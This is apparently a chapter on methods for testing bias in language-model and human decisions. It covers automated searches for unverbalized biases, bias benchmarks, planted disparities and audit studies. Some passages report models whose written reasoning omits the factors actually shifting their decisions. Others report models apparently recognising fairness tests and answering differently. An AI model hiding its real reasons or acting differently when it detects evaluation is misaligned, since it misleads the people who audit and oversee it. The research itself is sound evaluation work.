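Ribeiro and Lundberg ran that experiment to evaluate AdaTest, a tool that divides the search between a person and a language model. The person starts with a few test sentences. The tool prompts GPT-3 with some of these to generate dozens more, runs the new sentences through the program under test, and ranks them by how badly the program fails. The person looks at the top few and discards any that aren't real failures. The ones that remain go into GPT-3's next prompt, so each round builds on the failures already found.

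In one search, a commercial program for detecting sentiment labelled "I am a racial minority" as negative. In later rounds, it made similar errors on sentences such as "I am hard of hearing". A person had to check the sentences GPT-3 suggested, because one of them, "I am tired of being silenced", really is negative.

Ten experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with an earlier testing tool, and 24 non-experts found about ten times as many as they did without GPT-3's suggestions. Several outside red-teaming reviews of a company's system for matching text to videos had missed a gender bias that one short session with AdaTest revealed.

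### Features proposed by a model

AdaTest needs a person to check every round. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the whole search for unverbalized biases, which are factors that shift a model's decisions but that it doesn't cite in its written reasoning. An employer who checked for bias by reading that reasoning would miss them.

The tests covered seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, QwQ-32B and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). Each model decided whether to interview job applicants (1,336 résumés), approve loans (2,500 applications) and admit students to a university (1,500 applications). The loan and university applications were synthetic.

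The search first sorts the applications for each task into ten clusters of similar texts and takes three from each cluster. OpenAI's o3 model reads these 30 applications and proposes features that might affect the decision. It isn't given the tested model's answers, so it can't pick features just because they happened to coincide with rejections. For each feature, o3 also writes one instruction for strengthening it and another for removing or reversing it.

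A second model follows these instructions to produce two versions of each application. A third then rates up to 100 pairs per feature from 1 to 5 on how well they isolate that feature. The researchers dropped 235 of 556 features because fewer than 75 percent of their pairs scored 4 or 5. Résumé length failed because the longer versions also contained more achievements. School prestige failed because replacing Harvard with a community college often turned a four-year degree into a two-year one.

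Next, the tested model judges a sample of the original applications. If it cites a feature as a reason in more than 30 percent of its answers, the researchers drop that feature because it is not hidden. For each remaining feature, the model judges both versions of 200 applications, and the sample doubles at each later stage. The program drops any feature that the model cites in more than 30 percent of the decisions that changed between versions. It applies McNemar's test to the others, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of features.

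Checking the results at every stage gives chance several opportunities to produce a significant one. The program therefore uses a much stricter threshold in the early stages:

threshold = 2 × (1 − Φ(*z* / √*t*))

Here *t* is the share of the applications used so far, Φ is the normal distribution function, and *z* is the point on the bell curve that corresponds to the final threshold. With 80 features, the final threshold is 0.05/80, or about 0.0006. Halfway through the applications, the threshold is about 0.0000013. If a feature passes early, the program records it and stops testing it. The program also stops testing a feature if, after at least 25 changed decisions, it has less than a 1 percent chance of reaching significance. These rules cut the cost by about a third, to roughly $5,000 for all seven models.

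### Hidden reasons for hiring and lending

The search produced 52 findings, with shifts ranging from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points. Forty-six concerned sex, race, ethnicity or religion, and all 46 favoured women or minorities. Many findings were variations on the same bias. In hiring, for example, six of the features signalled sex in different ways, such as by changing a pronoun or a first name.

The familiar categories dominate partly because the researchers prompted o3 to look especially for features that should not affect the decision, and gave protected characteristics as an example. The other six findings concerned language. The last column of this table shows the results when the researchers tested the same feature in a different task, usually with a different model.

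| Feature | Where the search found it | Rise in acceptance (points) | In another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent Spanish | Hiring: QwQ-32B | 4.0 | No clear effect on loans |
| Correct English | Loans: Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.5, 4.8, 2.1 | 21.5-point rise in hiring, openly cited |
| Formal tone | Loans: Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B | 3.3, 4.4 | No clear effect on hiring |

The job ad didn't ask for Spanish. Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether any second language would raise acceptance by trying four languages on four of the other models, with 200 résumés each. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while the effects of French and German ranged from −2.5 to +2.0 points. Mandarin had a large effect on only one model. The pattern suggests that the models were responding partly to the ethnicity that Spanish implies, but none of these effects remained significant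 after correction.

In the researchers' main example, Claude Sonnet 4 evaluated two versions of a loan application that differed in one sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other, reasoning that good credit outweighed the same debts. Over the 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the decisions that changed.

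In another pair, a janitor reported an annual income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude called the income implausible for a janitor and suspected fraud. When it described him as African American, Claude called the same income strong and approved the loan. Each explanation looks reasonable by itself, so the inconsistency is visible only when the two are compared.

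The search deliberately leaves out biases that models mention in their answers, however large they are. Correct English raised acceptance in hiring by 21.5 points, but it didn't count as hidden because the model cited it in 79 percent of its answers. The search found no biases for Grok in university admissions, even though Grok often commented on applicants' likely race. In one case it wrote that Shanice was probably from an underrepresented minority and would add "diversity value". A model with no findings may therefore still take race into account.

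### Checking the automated judges

The results depend on how well a model, GPT-5-mini, judges whether an explanation cites a feature as a reason or merely mentions it. To check this, two of the researchers labelled 100 explanations by hand. The model's labels matched their consensus on 84 percent. It was wrong on 10 percent of the cases the researchers found clear and a third of those they found uncertain. It more often marked a feature as cited when the researchers did not than the reverse, so the search probably discarded some real hidden biases.

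There is weaker evidence for the accuracy of the judge that rated the pairs. One researcher rated 75 pairs, and the judge's rating was within one point of the researcher's on 80 percent of them. But a pair rated 4 is acceptable and a pair rated 3 is not, so a one-point difference can change whether a pair is acceptable.

Some strange applications got through. In the religion example, the applicant was called Miguel Garcia and belonged to a Hindu community, a combination unusual enough that a model might react to it. One student ranked second in the class with a grade average of 3.1 out of 4. In some pairs, the version meant to contain a feature contained its opposite.

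Even the researchers' showcase examples differ in more than the trait being tested. In a pair testing formal tone, the informal applicant wanted a loan to "just relax", while the formal one wanted to create lasting memories with family. The model may have responded to the family holiday rather than the formal wording. This is less of a problem for sex and race, where the program often changed only a name or a pronoun.

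Only 35 of the 52 findings have a 95 percent confidence interval that excludes zero, even though all 52 passed a strict correction. This is probably because the intervals were calculated with a method designed for two separate groups of applicants. That method ignores the pairing and makes the intervals too wide, so they are not a good reason to dismiss the other 17 findings.

### Questions that evolve

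Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, searched for questions that elicit bias instead of searching for features. Their method resembles AdaTest but runs without a person. A language model writes realistic requests for advice in which the user's sex, race or religion can be changed. The model under test answers each version three times, and a judge, GPT-5-mini, scores the answers. The program keeps the questions with the highest scores, rewrites others, and writes more about the topics that produced the most bias, while still trying new ones.

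The score is meant to reward unjustified differences and nothing else:

score = bias × (1 − relevance/5) × (1 − acknowledgement/5) × (1 − refusal/2)

The judge rates the first three from 1 to 5. Relevance is high if the answer should depend on the group, as with some medical advice. Acknowledgement is high if the model openly discusses the bias instead of just showing it. Refusal runs from 0 to 1 and is high if the answers differ because the model declined to answer for one group.

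The researchers built a benchmark called CAB from about 400 of the highest-scoring questions and gave it to nine other models. In one question, a start-up founder asked for an email proposing a fair split of the company among three founders. Grok-4 suggested 40 percent and the final say on decisions if the founder was a man, but an equal third if the founder was a woman. GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet showed the least bias overall. Scores fell by about 40 percent on average when names replaced explicit labels.

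No model's average score was above 1, which Staab and colleagues describe as low on a scale from 0 to 5. But the formula as published can't produce a score above 3.2, and it gives 0.64 to an answer with no bias, no relevance and no acknowledgement. This makes an average just below 1 harder to interpret than it looks.

### Working from a fixed list

*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) presents CAFFE, a testing framework that follows a more fixed procedure. It starts with 1,508 stereotypes from an existing dataset, each consisting of a topic, a disadvantaged group and an advantaged one. A language model turns each stereotype into pairs of prompts that differ only in the group. CAFFE then measures how similar the tested model's two answers are, and the pair fails if the similarity is below a threshold, which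 the researchers set at 0.9.

A fixed list makes a test easier to repeat and audit, but it can't reveal a bias that isn't on the list. The bigger weakness is that the failure rate depends on how the test measures similarity. GPT-4o mini failed 75 percent of pairs under one measure and at most 6.3 percent under another. Parziale and colleagues chose the first measure because it flagged the most failures, but they had no independent record of which pairs were unfair.

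One example prompt in the CAFFE paper asks how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men, and another asks the same about straight men. Good answers to the two should differ, because the two groups may face different expectations. CAFFE has no equivalent of CAB's relevance score, so the tester must decide which differences are unfair. Models also tend to word their answers differently when given the same prompt twice. A failure rate of 75 percent is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often two answers to an identical prompt would fail, and the paper doesn't report that figure.

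### Existence and prevalence

As with any red-teaming, finding that Grok-4 favours a male founder in one request doesn't show how often its users encounter such a bias. The 76 percent success rate for faulty maths at DEF CON, for example, is the share of hand-picked submissions that the judges accepted, not the chance that a chatbot gets a sum wrong.

To build CAB, Staab and colleagues explored 5,126 questions about sex, 11,521 about race and 8,140 about religion. They kept 266, 223 and 247 of these (5, 2 and 3 percent), then removed duplicates and badly written ones. These shares aren't rates of bias in ordinary use, because the program kept steering towards subjects that had already produced bias, which raises the share, and it stopped once it had enough questions. The researchers also cite earlier studies that found limited bias in average conversations.

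Figures for a whole benchmark can mislead in the same way. More than 65 percent of the questions about sex drew a biased answer from at least one of the nine models. If each model gave a biased answer to just 11 percent of the questions, independently of the others, the figure would be about 65 percent, because 1 − 0.89⁹ ≈ 0.65.

The search by Arcuschin and colleagues comes closer to measuring prevalence, because it calculates an average shift over a defined set of applications. But a bank can't assume that the same 3.7-point shift would apply to its own applicants, since the applications were synthetic and included janitors with six-figure incomes.

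Some findings may also be false alarms. If a judge wrongly gave a high score to 2 percent of harmless questions, a search through 11,521 of them would produce about 230 apparent biases, roughly as many as the researchers found for race. Asking each question three times reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. People checked the questions in CAB for clarity and repetition, but that check didn't confirm that the answers were biased.

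Selection also exaggerates the size of real effects, because a feature is more likely to pass a strict threshold when chance inflates its estimate. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest reading their shifts as lower bounds, since their strict rules exclude borderline cases. Those exclusions are a good reason to think that they missed some biases, but not that they underestimated the ones they found.

Their follow-up experiments show how much an early estimate can change. In the first 200 résumés, fluent Spanish seemed to raise Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate by 5.0 points. In a second experiment, the researchers rewrote about 1,336 résumés three times and gave each set to the same model, which produced rises of 2.6, 1.4 and 0.7 points. The wording and the model's temperature setting differed between the two experiments, so chance may not explain the whole drop. The second experiment also included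 four features that the search had flagged in other models and five that it had not. The flagged features shifted Gemma's decisions by 1.6 points on average and the others by 2.0, so whether a feature had been flagged in other models was a poor guide to its effect on Gemma.

A tester should therefore treat the result of a search as a hypothesis and run an ordinary paired test on it. The test should use cases that the search never used, preferably drawn at random from real applications or questions. The simplest way to get them is to set some cases aside before the search begins. The tester should also choose the wording and the analysis before running the test, and should search again after any attempt to fix the bias. When Ribeiro and Lundberg retrained a model to stop labelling neutral statements about immigration as negative, it began to label "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral.

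Random sampling can't replace the search, because it often misses rare failures. If a tester checks 300 randomly chosen questions and finds no bias, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent. At that rate, a chatbot that answers a million such questions a day would give 10,000 biased answers daily.

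## Checking that the test itself works

When a paired test shows no gap, the decision-maker may be fair, or the test may be faulty, for example because the sample is too small. A test can also show a gap that has nothing to do with bias. Vohra and Ravikiran checked their test of five language models for both kinds of mistake and found one of each.

They wanted to know how widely a puzzling result from *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) applied. Lukk had asked fourteen models to judge requests for charitable aid. The models favoured minority claimants when they rated requests one at a time, but placed some of the same groups lower when they ranked requests side by side. If the format of a question can reverse a bias, that might explain why tests of the same model disagree.

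Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the reversal in hiring, consumer lending and emergency triage (deciding which patients need urgent care). They sent 40,726 requests to three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two open ones (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3). In each field they took 12 files and put 40 names on each, five for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes. The models rated the files from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked them in sets of four. For each field and format, the researchers planned to compare Black, Hispanic and Asian people with white people, and women with men, which made 36 comparisons. None was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

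### Planting a bias of known size

A planted disparity is a bias that the tester inserts to see whether the test finds it. The easiest place to insert it is in the recorded answers. With 10,000 pairs of résumés, the tester could change 100 yeses for Black-sounding names to noes and run the analysis again. The gap in yes rates should move by one percentage point. If it doesn't, the analysis contains a mistake, such as a mislabelled column.

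Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of four sizes in the triage rankings. A disparity of 1 is roughly one place in the ranking.

| Planted | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates rise with the planted sizes, so the analysis responds to bias. But the intervals for the two smallest planted disparities include zero, and a tester who didn't know about them would have reported no clear gap. This matters because the biases in dispute are small. The largest ranking penalty Lukk found was 0.067 places. The check also covers only one format in one field.

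Planting a disparity in the answers can't show whether the models noticed the names. A tester could check that by planting a bias in the model instead, for example by adding an instruction to mark down applicants who seem to be Black. If no gap appears, the model didn't follow the instruction, the names are too weak a cue, or the answer format is too coarse to show a gap.

### Comparisons that should show nothing

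A placebo contrast compares versions that should get the same result, so any gap between them is a false alarm. The unchanged files in the second fingerprint experiment served as a placebo contrast, as did the two white men's names in the test of pain ratings.

A single placebo contrast proves little, because even a sound test gives a false positive one time in twenty at the 5 percent level. A better check is to shuffle the names within one racial group into pretend groups many times. Out of 1,000 shuffles, about 50 should give a significant result. If 150 do, the standard errors are too small, perhaps because the analysis treats related cases as independent.

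Vohra and Ravikiran built two kinds of placebo into their rankings. In a transparent set, the model was given four copies of the same file, each with a name from a different racial group. The placebo version used four names from one group and varied only a hobby or a neighbourhood. In a disguised set, the four files also differed in quality, so no single prompt looked like a test of race. Across many prompts, each racial group appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position, so the researchers could separate the effect of race from the effects of quality and position. The placebo version again used names from one group, sorted into pretend groups.

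The models gave all four files the same rank in every transparent set that varied race, but they also did so in every transparent set that varied only a hobby or a neighbourhood. The prompt allowed equal ranks, which are a sensible answer when the files are practically identical. The ties therefore don't show whether the models had racial preferences or hid them because they detected a test of racial bias. All the evidence from the rankings comes from the disguised sets.

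### The smallest bias the test could find

The detection floor is the smallest bias a test could reliably have found. For 80 percent power at the 5 percent level, it is

detection floor ≈ 2.8 × standard error

where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84, the same two numbers as in the calculation of sample size. Vohra and Ravikiran set out to rule out effects as large as Lukk's, which were an advantage of 0.090 rating points for Black claimants and a penalty of 0.067 places for Asian ones.

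| Outcome | Detection floor | Effect to rule out | Ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, ratings | 0.064 points | 0.090 | Yes |
| Lending, ratings | 0.042 points | 0.090 | Yes |
| Triage, ratings | 0.026 points | 0.090 | Yes |
| Hiring, rankings (first sample) | 0.251 places | 0.067 | No |
| Hiring, rankings (with added data) | 0.074 places | 0.067 | Yes |
| Lending, rankings | 0.132 places | 0.067 | No |
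| Triage, rankings | 0.232 places | 0.067 | No |

The last column depends on the results as well as the floor. With the added data, the hiring rankings could not reliably have detected a penalty of 0.067 places, but the estimate was so close to zero (0.008) that an equivalence test could still exclude any gap larger than 0.052. The lending and triage rankings were so imprecise that even an estimate of exactly zero would have left gaps of about 0.08 places possible for lending and 0.14 for triage.

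The ratings data rule out an advantage as large as the one in charitable aid, but not a smaller one. Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than white applicants in hiring and 0.045 higher in lending, and both 95 percent intervals exclude zero. In triage the difference was only 0.003 points. The lending result has a p-value between 0.002 and 0.003, but the smallest of the 36 p-values must be below about 0.0014 to be significant after the correction. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore say that the hiring advantage missed the corrected threshold, not that it was zero.

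The hiring rankings raise a different problem, because the researchers added 600 disguised sets after seeing that the first 150 gave too imprecise an estimate. Collecting data until the answer looks right can make almost any result significant. But the 600 new sets alone gave an estimate of 0.005 places, with an interval from −0.054 to 0.064, which excludes a gap of 0.067.

That interval compares Black applicants with white ones. Lukk had found a ranking penalty for Asian claimants but none for Black claimants. The added data therefore rule out a penalty for Black job applicants as large as the one Asian claimants faced in charitable aid, but they do not show whether Asian job applicants face one.

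### Changing the question

Lukk based the aid requests on a collection of 1.3 million GoFundMe campaigns, but wrote the text by hand to avoid introducing a model's biases. Each request was for help with medical bills, rent or education, and gave one of five explanations of how the person came to need it. The models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked sets of requests, and divided $10,000 among the people in a set.

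In ratings, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. In rankings, Asian claimants came 0.067 places lower than white claimants, or about one place in every fifteen rankings. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 places lower, but the interval includes zero, and there was no clear difference for Black claimants. The reversal is therefore clear only for Asian claimants, and the effects are small.

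The models responded much more strongly to the reason for the need. Claimants whose trouble had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than those who had brought it on themselves. People who blamed drinking or something similar received $795 more if they said they were getting treatment or otherwise making amends. These results are a rough check on the test, because they show that the content of the appeals affected the models' decisions and that the format could detect a preference. The results also depended on the wording of the prompt. On a subset of appeals, the median model's bonus for making amends rose from $100 to $467 when the prompt told the models to consider who was most deserving.

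Vohra and Ravikiran found no such reversal, but their direct test for one was weak. In hiring, the difference between the rating effect and the ranking effect for Black applicants was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17, which is wide enough to include a reversal as large as Lukk's. The evidence against a reversal comes from the equivalence tests.

The two studies differed in several ways that might explain the disagreement. Lukk's ranking prompt did not offer ties, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran allowed them because a forced choice between identical files produces an arbitrary order. Vohra and Ravikiran suggest that the forced choice may explain part of the reversal. It seems unlikely to explain much of it, because their models never gave ties in the disguised sets, even though they could. Also, when they recalculated Lukk's penalty for Asian claimants, it was larger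 in disguised sets (0.075 places) than in transparent ones (0.050).

The materials may also explain the difference in results. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave Lukk's appeals to their own five models, Asian claimants ranked 0.064 places lower and Black claimants scored 0.193 points higher. Both effects were in the same direction as Lukk's, but both intervals include zero. A name may affect decisions more in a plea from someone facing eviction than in a credit file, but neither study tested this.

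Format can't be the only reason tests disagree. In Lukk's own summary of earlier research, tests that asked models to rate one candidate at a time found bias in favour of minorities in some cases and against them in others.

When a model compares several candidates, their order matters too. In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised sets, the first candidate on the list gained 0.11 places. If a tester had always listed the white candidate first, this would have looked like a racial gap one and a half times the size of Lukk's. The order effect was 0.094 standard deviations and the largest demographic effect was 0.049, though the data can't establish that order mattered more. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) asked models to choose between academics requesting things such as paywalled articles. One change of order multiplied the odds that a model chose a tenured professor by about 1.8, while the region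 the requests came from made no clear difference. Rotating the order, so that each group appears equally often in each position, keeps this effect out of the measured gap between groups.

A tester should at least try the format that the real system uses, though some format changes don't affect the result. Vohra and Ravikiran had the models submit their decisions through a function call, the way software usually collects them, and again found no clear gap between Black and white applicants.

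### Making sure both groups had the same cases

Vohra and Ravikiran also repeated part of the hiring test with reworded rating instructions. Under one new wording, applicants with Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower than those with white names. This gap was about seven times as large as the one in the main hiring test, and in the opposite direction.

The cause was the way their program had assigned names to résumés. Suppose a tester has 12 résumés and names from four racial groups, and cycles through both lists in order. The first résumé gets a white name, the second a Black name, the third a Hispanic name, the fourth an Asian name, and the fifth a white name again. Because 12 is a multiple of 4, every pass through the résumés repeats the same pairings, so the first résumé always gets a white name. With 13 résumés, every pairing would eventually come up.

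Under the original wording, the résumés given Black names in the repeat test had an average rating of 2.96, and those given white names had averaged 3.39. When the researchers compared ratings of the same résumés, the new wording changed the racial gap by only −0.01 points. They then reassigned the names so that each résumé got equal numbers from every group, and the change was +0.01 points.

Random or balanced assignment normally prevents one group's names from appearing on better cases than another's, but only across the full set of cases. Vohra and Ravikiran's main test was perfectly balanced, but an imbalance appeared in a smaller follow-up. Dropping unusable answers can also create an imbalance, as can vacancies that close before all the applications arrive. Before looking at the gap between groups in any subset, the tester should compare the average quality of the cases that each group's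 names appeared on.

### When models notice the test

Lukk's results on dividing money suggest that models may behave differently when a test is obvious. The median model split the $10,000 equally every time when the appeals in a set differed only in the claimants' race, but in only 2 percent of sets when the appeals also described different situations. The average gap between white claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121.

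One explanation is that the models noticed the comparison and gave the answer their training had encouraged. Lukk points out that they almost never split the money equally when otherwise identical appeals gave different reasons for the need. But that reason is relevant to who should get help. A hobby is a better comparison for race because neither is relevant, and Vohra and Ravikiran's models always tied files that differed in a hobby. Lukk also allows that an equal split may be the right answer when only the names differ.

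The increase to $121 is also hard to interpret. The $121 is the average size of the models' gaps, ignoring direction, so random variation pushes it up even if no model is biased. Equal splits contain no random variation. None of Lukk's seven kinds of set was a placebo, so the study can't show how large a gap two lists of white names would have produced.

In a new conversation, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had answered earlier and asked what the request was for. In one version, the model picked from five options, one of which was a test of fairness or demographic bias. In the other, it answered in its own words.

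| What the model had ranked | Picked "fairness test" from the list | Described a fairness or bias test unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Same file, four racial groups | 100% | 89% |
| Same file, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% |
| Different files, four racial groups | 70% | 2% |
| Different files, one racial group (placebo) | 74% | 5% |

The 70 percent is poor evidence that the disguise failed, because the models picked the same option even more often for the placebo sets, which had no racial contrast. The list of options was probably suggesting the answer. The 2 percent may be too low, since a model can suspect a test without mentioning it, and the researchers scored the free answers with an unvalidated keyword rule. Neither question can show whether suspecting a test changed a model's ranking.

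Testers should disguise the comparison whenever they show a model several candidates at once. Showing one candidate at a time also helps. No model described a single file as a fairness test unprompted, though some often picked that option from the list.

### When people notice the test

Employers and officials can also work out that someone is testing them, and unlike the Houston analysts, they get no reward for reporting it. Balfe, Button and colleagues (2021), in *Infrequent Identity Signals and Detection Risks in Audit Correspondence Studies*, argue that detection is most likely when the test involves a group the recipient seldom hears from. In their experiment, sending more than one message from an uncommon minority led recipients to detect the test, which made discrimination look smaller than it was.

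A pilot by some of the same researchers, *Sexual Orientation Discrimination in Mortgage Lending* (Button, Hadah and colleagues), ran this risk by emailing 110 mortgage officers four times each over four weeks. Two of the four emails came from same-sex married couples, which an officer might find odd. Officers answered 72 percent of emails from husbands in different-sex couples, and the rate was about 25 percentage points lower for male couples and 34 points lower for female couples. If some officers did become suspicious, the true gaps may be larger, but with so few officers the estimates are imprecise.

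Sending each recipient only one message avoids the risk that they will notice a matched pair, but it loses the advantages of pairing, so the tester needs more recipients. Several applications are less conspicuous when the names are common and the employer is large.

Testers increasingly use language models to write their letters, and recipients may react to that too. *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023) reports an experiment that sent more than 32,000 messages to about 7,000 American state legislators. They replied to 15.4 percent of the messages written by GPT-3 and 17.3 percent of those written by people. The difference is small but nearly as large as the racial gap among the 108 big employers, so a tester should never have a model write one group's letters and a person write the other's. A reply doesn't prove that the recipient believed the letter.

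Campbell and Bolet (2021), in *Measuring MPs' Responsiveness*, draw lessons from the public fallout over their email experiment on members of parliament. Such publicity could make officials warier of later experiments, including those by other teams.

### Whether a test predicts real decisions

Even a test that passes all these checks measures only behaviour in the test. There is good evidence that callback tests predict the results of later callback tests, but using them to predict who gets hired is harder. The callback gaps at the 108 large employers largely persisted from the early waves to the late ones.

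Cahuc, Carcillo and colleagues (2019), in *When Correspondence Studies Fail to Detect Hiring Discrimination*, sent applications from fictitious 20-year-olds for low-skilled jobs across France. Private employers were half as likely to call back applicants with North African names as those with French names, while in the public sector names made no difference. However, the researchers also surveyed recruiters and found similarly strong prejudice against North Africans in both sectors. Earlier studies had found North Africans as under-represented among public-sector hires as among private-sector ones. A tester with just the callback results would normally conclude that only private employers discriminated.

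To explain this, Cahuc and colleagues built a model of hiring in two stages. An employer pays for each interview, then hires the best candidate. Public recruiters lose more by leaving a job unfilled, because the wage doesn't come out of their own budget, so they interview more people, including more from minorities. They can then discriminate when choosing whom to hire. When the researchers fitted the model to French labour data, it implied that discrimination after the interview was stronger in the public sector, and that callbacks were a poor guide to it. They did not observe final hiring decisions, so this conclusion depends on the model. The callback gap in the private sector is still discrimination, because nobody gets the job without an interview.

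In *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) simulated what happens after a language model passes a test. They had five small models summarise 250 invented résumés for social workers, each under white, Black, Asian and Hispanic names. A standard score, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference version, was almost the same for every group. By that measure, Llama-2-7B was fair and was also the best of the five.

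The researchers then gave Llama's summaries to another language model, which played a hiring manager. It chose white candidates for interview at a rate about 5 percent higher than Black or Hispanic ones. The bias shrank when Llama summarised the résumés without names and the researchers added the names afterwards, so most of it probably came from the summaries. Comparing the summaries' length and tone across groups would have been a better warning of this bias than the standard score.

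Zollo and colleagues also showed that a ranking of models can depend on which model writes the test questions. They had seven models write questions meant to draw out offensive remarks about women, then put these questions to four chatbots. Llama3-8B looked worst overall, but it looked best when Mistral-7B wrote the questions. In another experiment, Gemma-2-9B seemed less biased than the smaller Gemma-2-2B when each answered single questions, but more biased in longer conversations. *HALF* (2025) tested eight models on 12 datasets chosen to resemble real uses, and found that a strong score on a neutral benchmark did not guarantee fairness in realistic tasks.

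All of this evidence about language models comes from simulations or prepared datasets, so it shows how a test score could mislead an employer, but not how often that happens. An employer could check its own test by taking a random sample of the applications its system has just processed, rerunning them with the names changed, and comparing the gap in results with the gap in the original test. If the two gaps differ widely, the original test was a poor guide to that system, no matter how well it recovered the planted disparities.

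## Testing people who decide with AI advice

Most companies that use AI in hiring still have a person review its output. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21 percent of companies rejected applicants without human review. The applicant's outcome then depends on what the reviewer decides after seeing the model's advice. A tester can't measure the bias in that decision by testing the reviewer and the model separately, because the reviewer may correct a biased recommendation, copy it, or amplify it by trusting praise for one group more than praise for another.

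Even an unbiased model can leave a reviewer's bias intact, as *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) shows mathematically. Suppose a recruiter wrongly believes that one group performs 8 points worse than another. If the model's predictions take group into account, a rational recruiter combines them with the old belief:

gap in judgement = *w* × predicted gap + (1 − *w*) × gap the recruiter already believed in

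Here *w* is the weight the recruiter gives the predictions. With a predicted gap of zero and a weight of 0.75, the 8-point gap shrinks to 2 points. But if the developer removes group from the model to make it fair, the model would pass a paired test, but its predictions contain no information about how the groups compare, so the whole 8-point gap remains.

### Randomising the advice as well as the cue

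To test the reviewer and the model together, the tester randomises the name on each application and the advice that comes with it (invite, reject or none). These invented figures show the percentage of applicants that reviewers invite to an interview.

| Advice | White-sounding name | Black-sounding name | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 46 | 4 |
| Invite | 72 | 60 | 12 |
| Reject | 32 | 28 | 4 |

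Without advice, reviewers favour white-sounding names by 4 points. Changing the advice from "reject" to "invite" raises the invitation rate by 40 points for white-sounding names and 32 for Black-sounding ones. The interaction is the difference between these two effects:

(72 − 32) − (60 − 28) = 8 percentage points

If reviewers responded to advice the same way for both groups, the interaction would be zero. The difference comes from advice to invite, which raises the rate above the no-advice row by 22 points for white-sounding names but only 14 for Black-sounding ones. Advice to reject lowers both rates by 18 points.

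The tester can combine these figures with a paired test of the model. If the model recommends half the applicants in each group, reviewers will invite 52 percent of those with white-sounding names and 44 percent of those with Black-sounding names. The gap doubles from 4 points to 8 even though the model is unbiased. If the model recommends 55 percent of the first group and 45 percent of the second, the final gap is 11.6 points, which is larger than either the reviewers' own gap or the model's.

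This calculation assumes that reviewers treat real advice as they treated random advice. They may not, because random advice is sometimes absurd. Using borderline applications helps, because either recommendation is believable. The applications should also be fictitious or from closed vacancies, so that nobody misses out on a job because of random advice.

An 80 percent chance of detecting an 8-point interaction requires about 1,200 decisions in each of the four cells with advice, or nearly 5,000 altogether, assuming invitation rates near 50 percent and independent decisions. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) recommends also comparing advice with and without a rationale, because an unsupported rationale can still look authoritative.

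### Copying a biased recommendation

Wilson and colleagues varied the direction of the advice in an experiment with American participants from Prolific, a site for paid online studies. In each trial, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were qualified men, two of them white and the other two Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. Separate raters had judged the four men's work histories to be about equally good. Names and memberships of student and cultural organisations signalled race. The fifth candidate was unqualified, so anyone paying attention had to choose two candidates of one race and one of the other.

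Participants first chose without advice, then saw neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice in random order. The researchers simulated the advice, basing the moderate bias on how often real language models had ranked white candidates near the top. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. After exclusions, the data covered 528 participants and 1,526 trials. The table shows how often the advice favoured the white candidates and how often participants did, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

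| Advice | High-status jobs: advice | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: advice | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately favours white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Severely favours white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Moderately favours the others | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severely favours the others | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

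Participants mostly copied the advice and clearly resisted it only when it was severely biased. For high-status jobs, severely biased advice shifted their choices by about 40 points in either direction compared with no advice. The similar shift in both directions suggests they copied the bias without amplifying it for one race.

The experiment probably exaggerates how readily people would copy advice in a real job. Participants lost nothing by using the advice to break the tie, because the four qualified candidates were about equally good. The researchers also dropped the 15 percent of trials in which someone chose the unqualified candidate, whom the advice never recommended. Careless participants were more likely to choose him if they ignored the advice than if they copied it, so the exclusions may have raised the apparent rate of copying.

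Wilson and colleagues say that people chose all groups at equal rates without advice or with neutral advice, but the experiment was too imprecise to establish that. For low-status jobs, even a 12-point difference between the two rates was not statistically significant.

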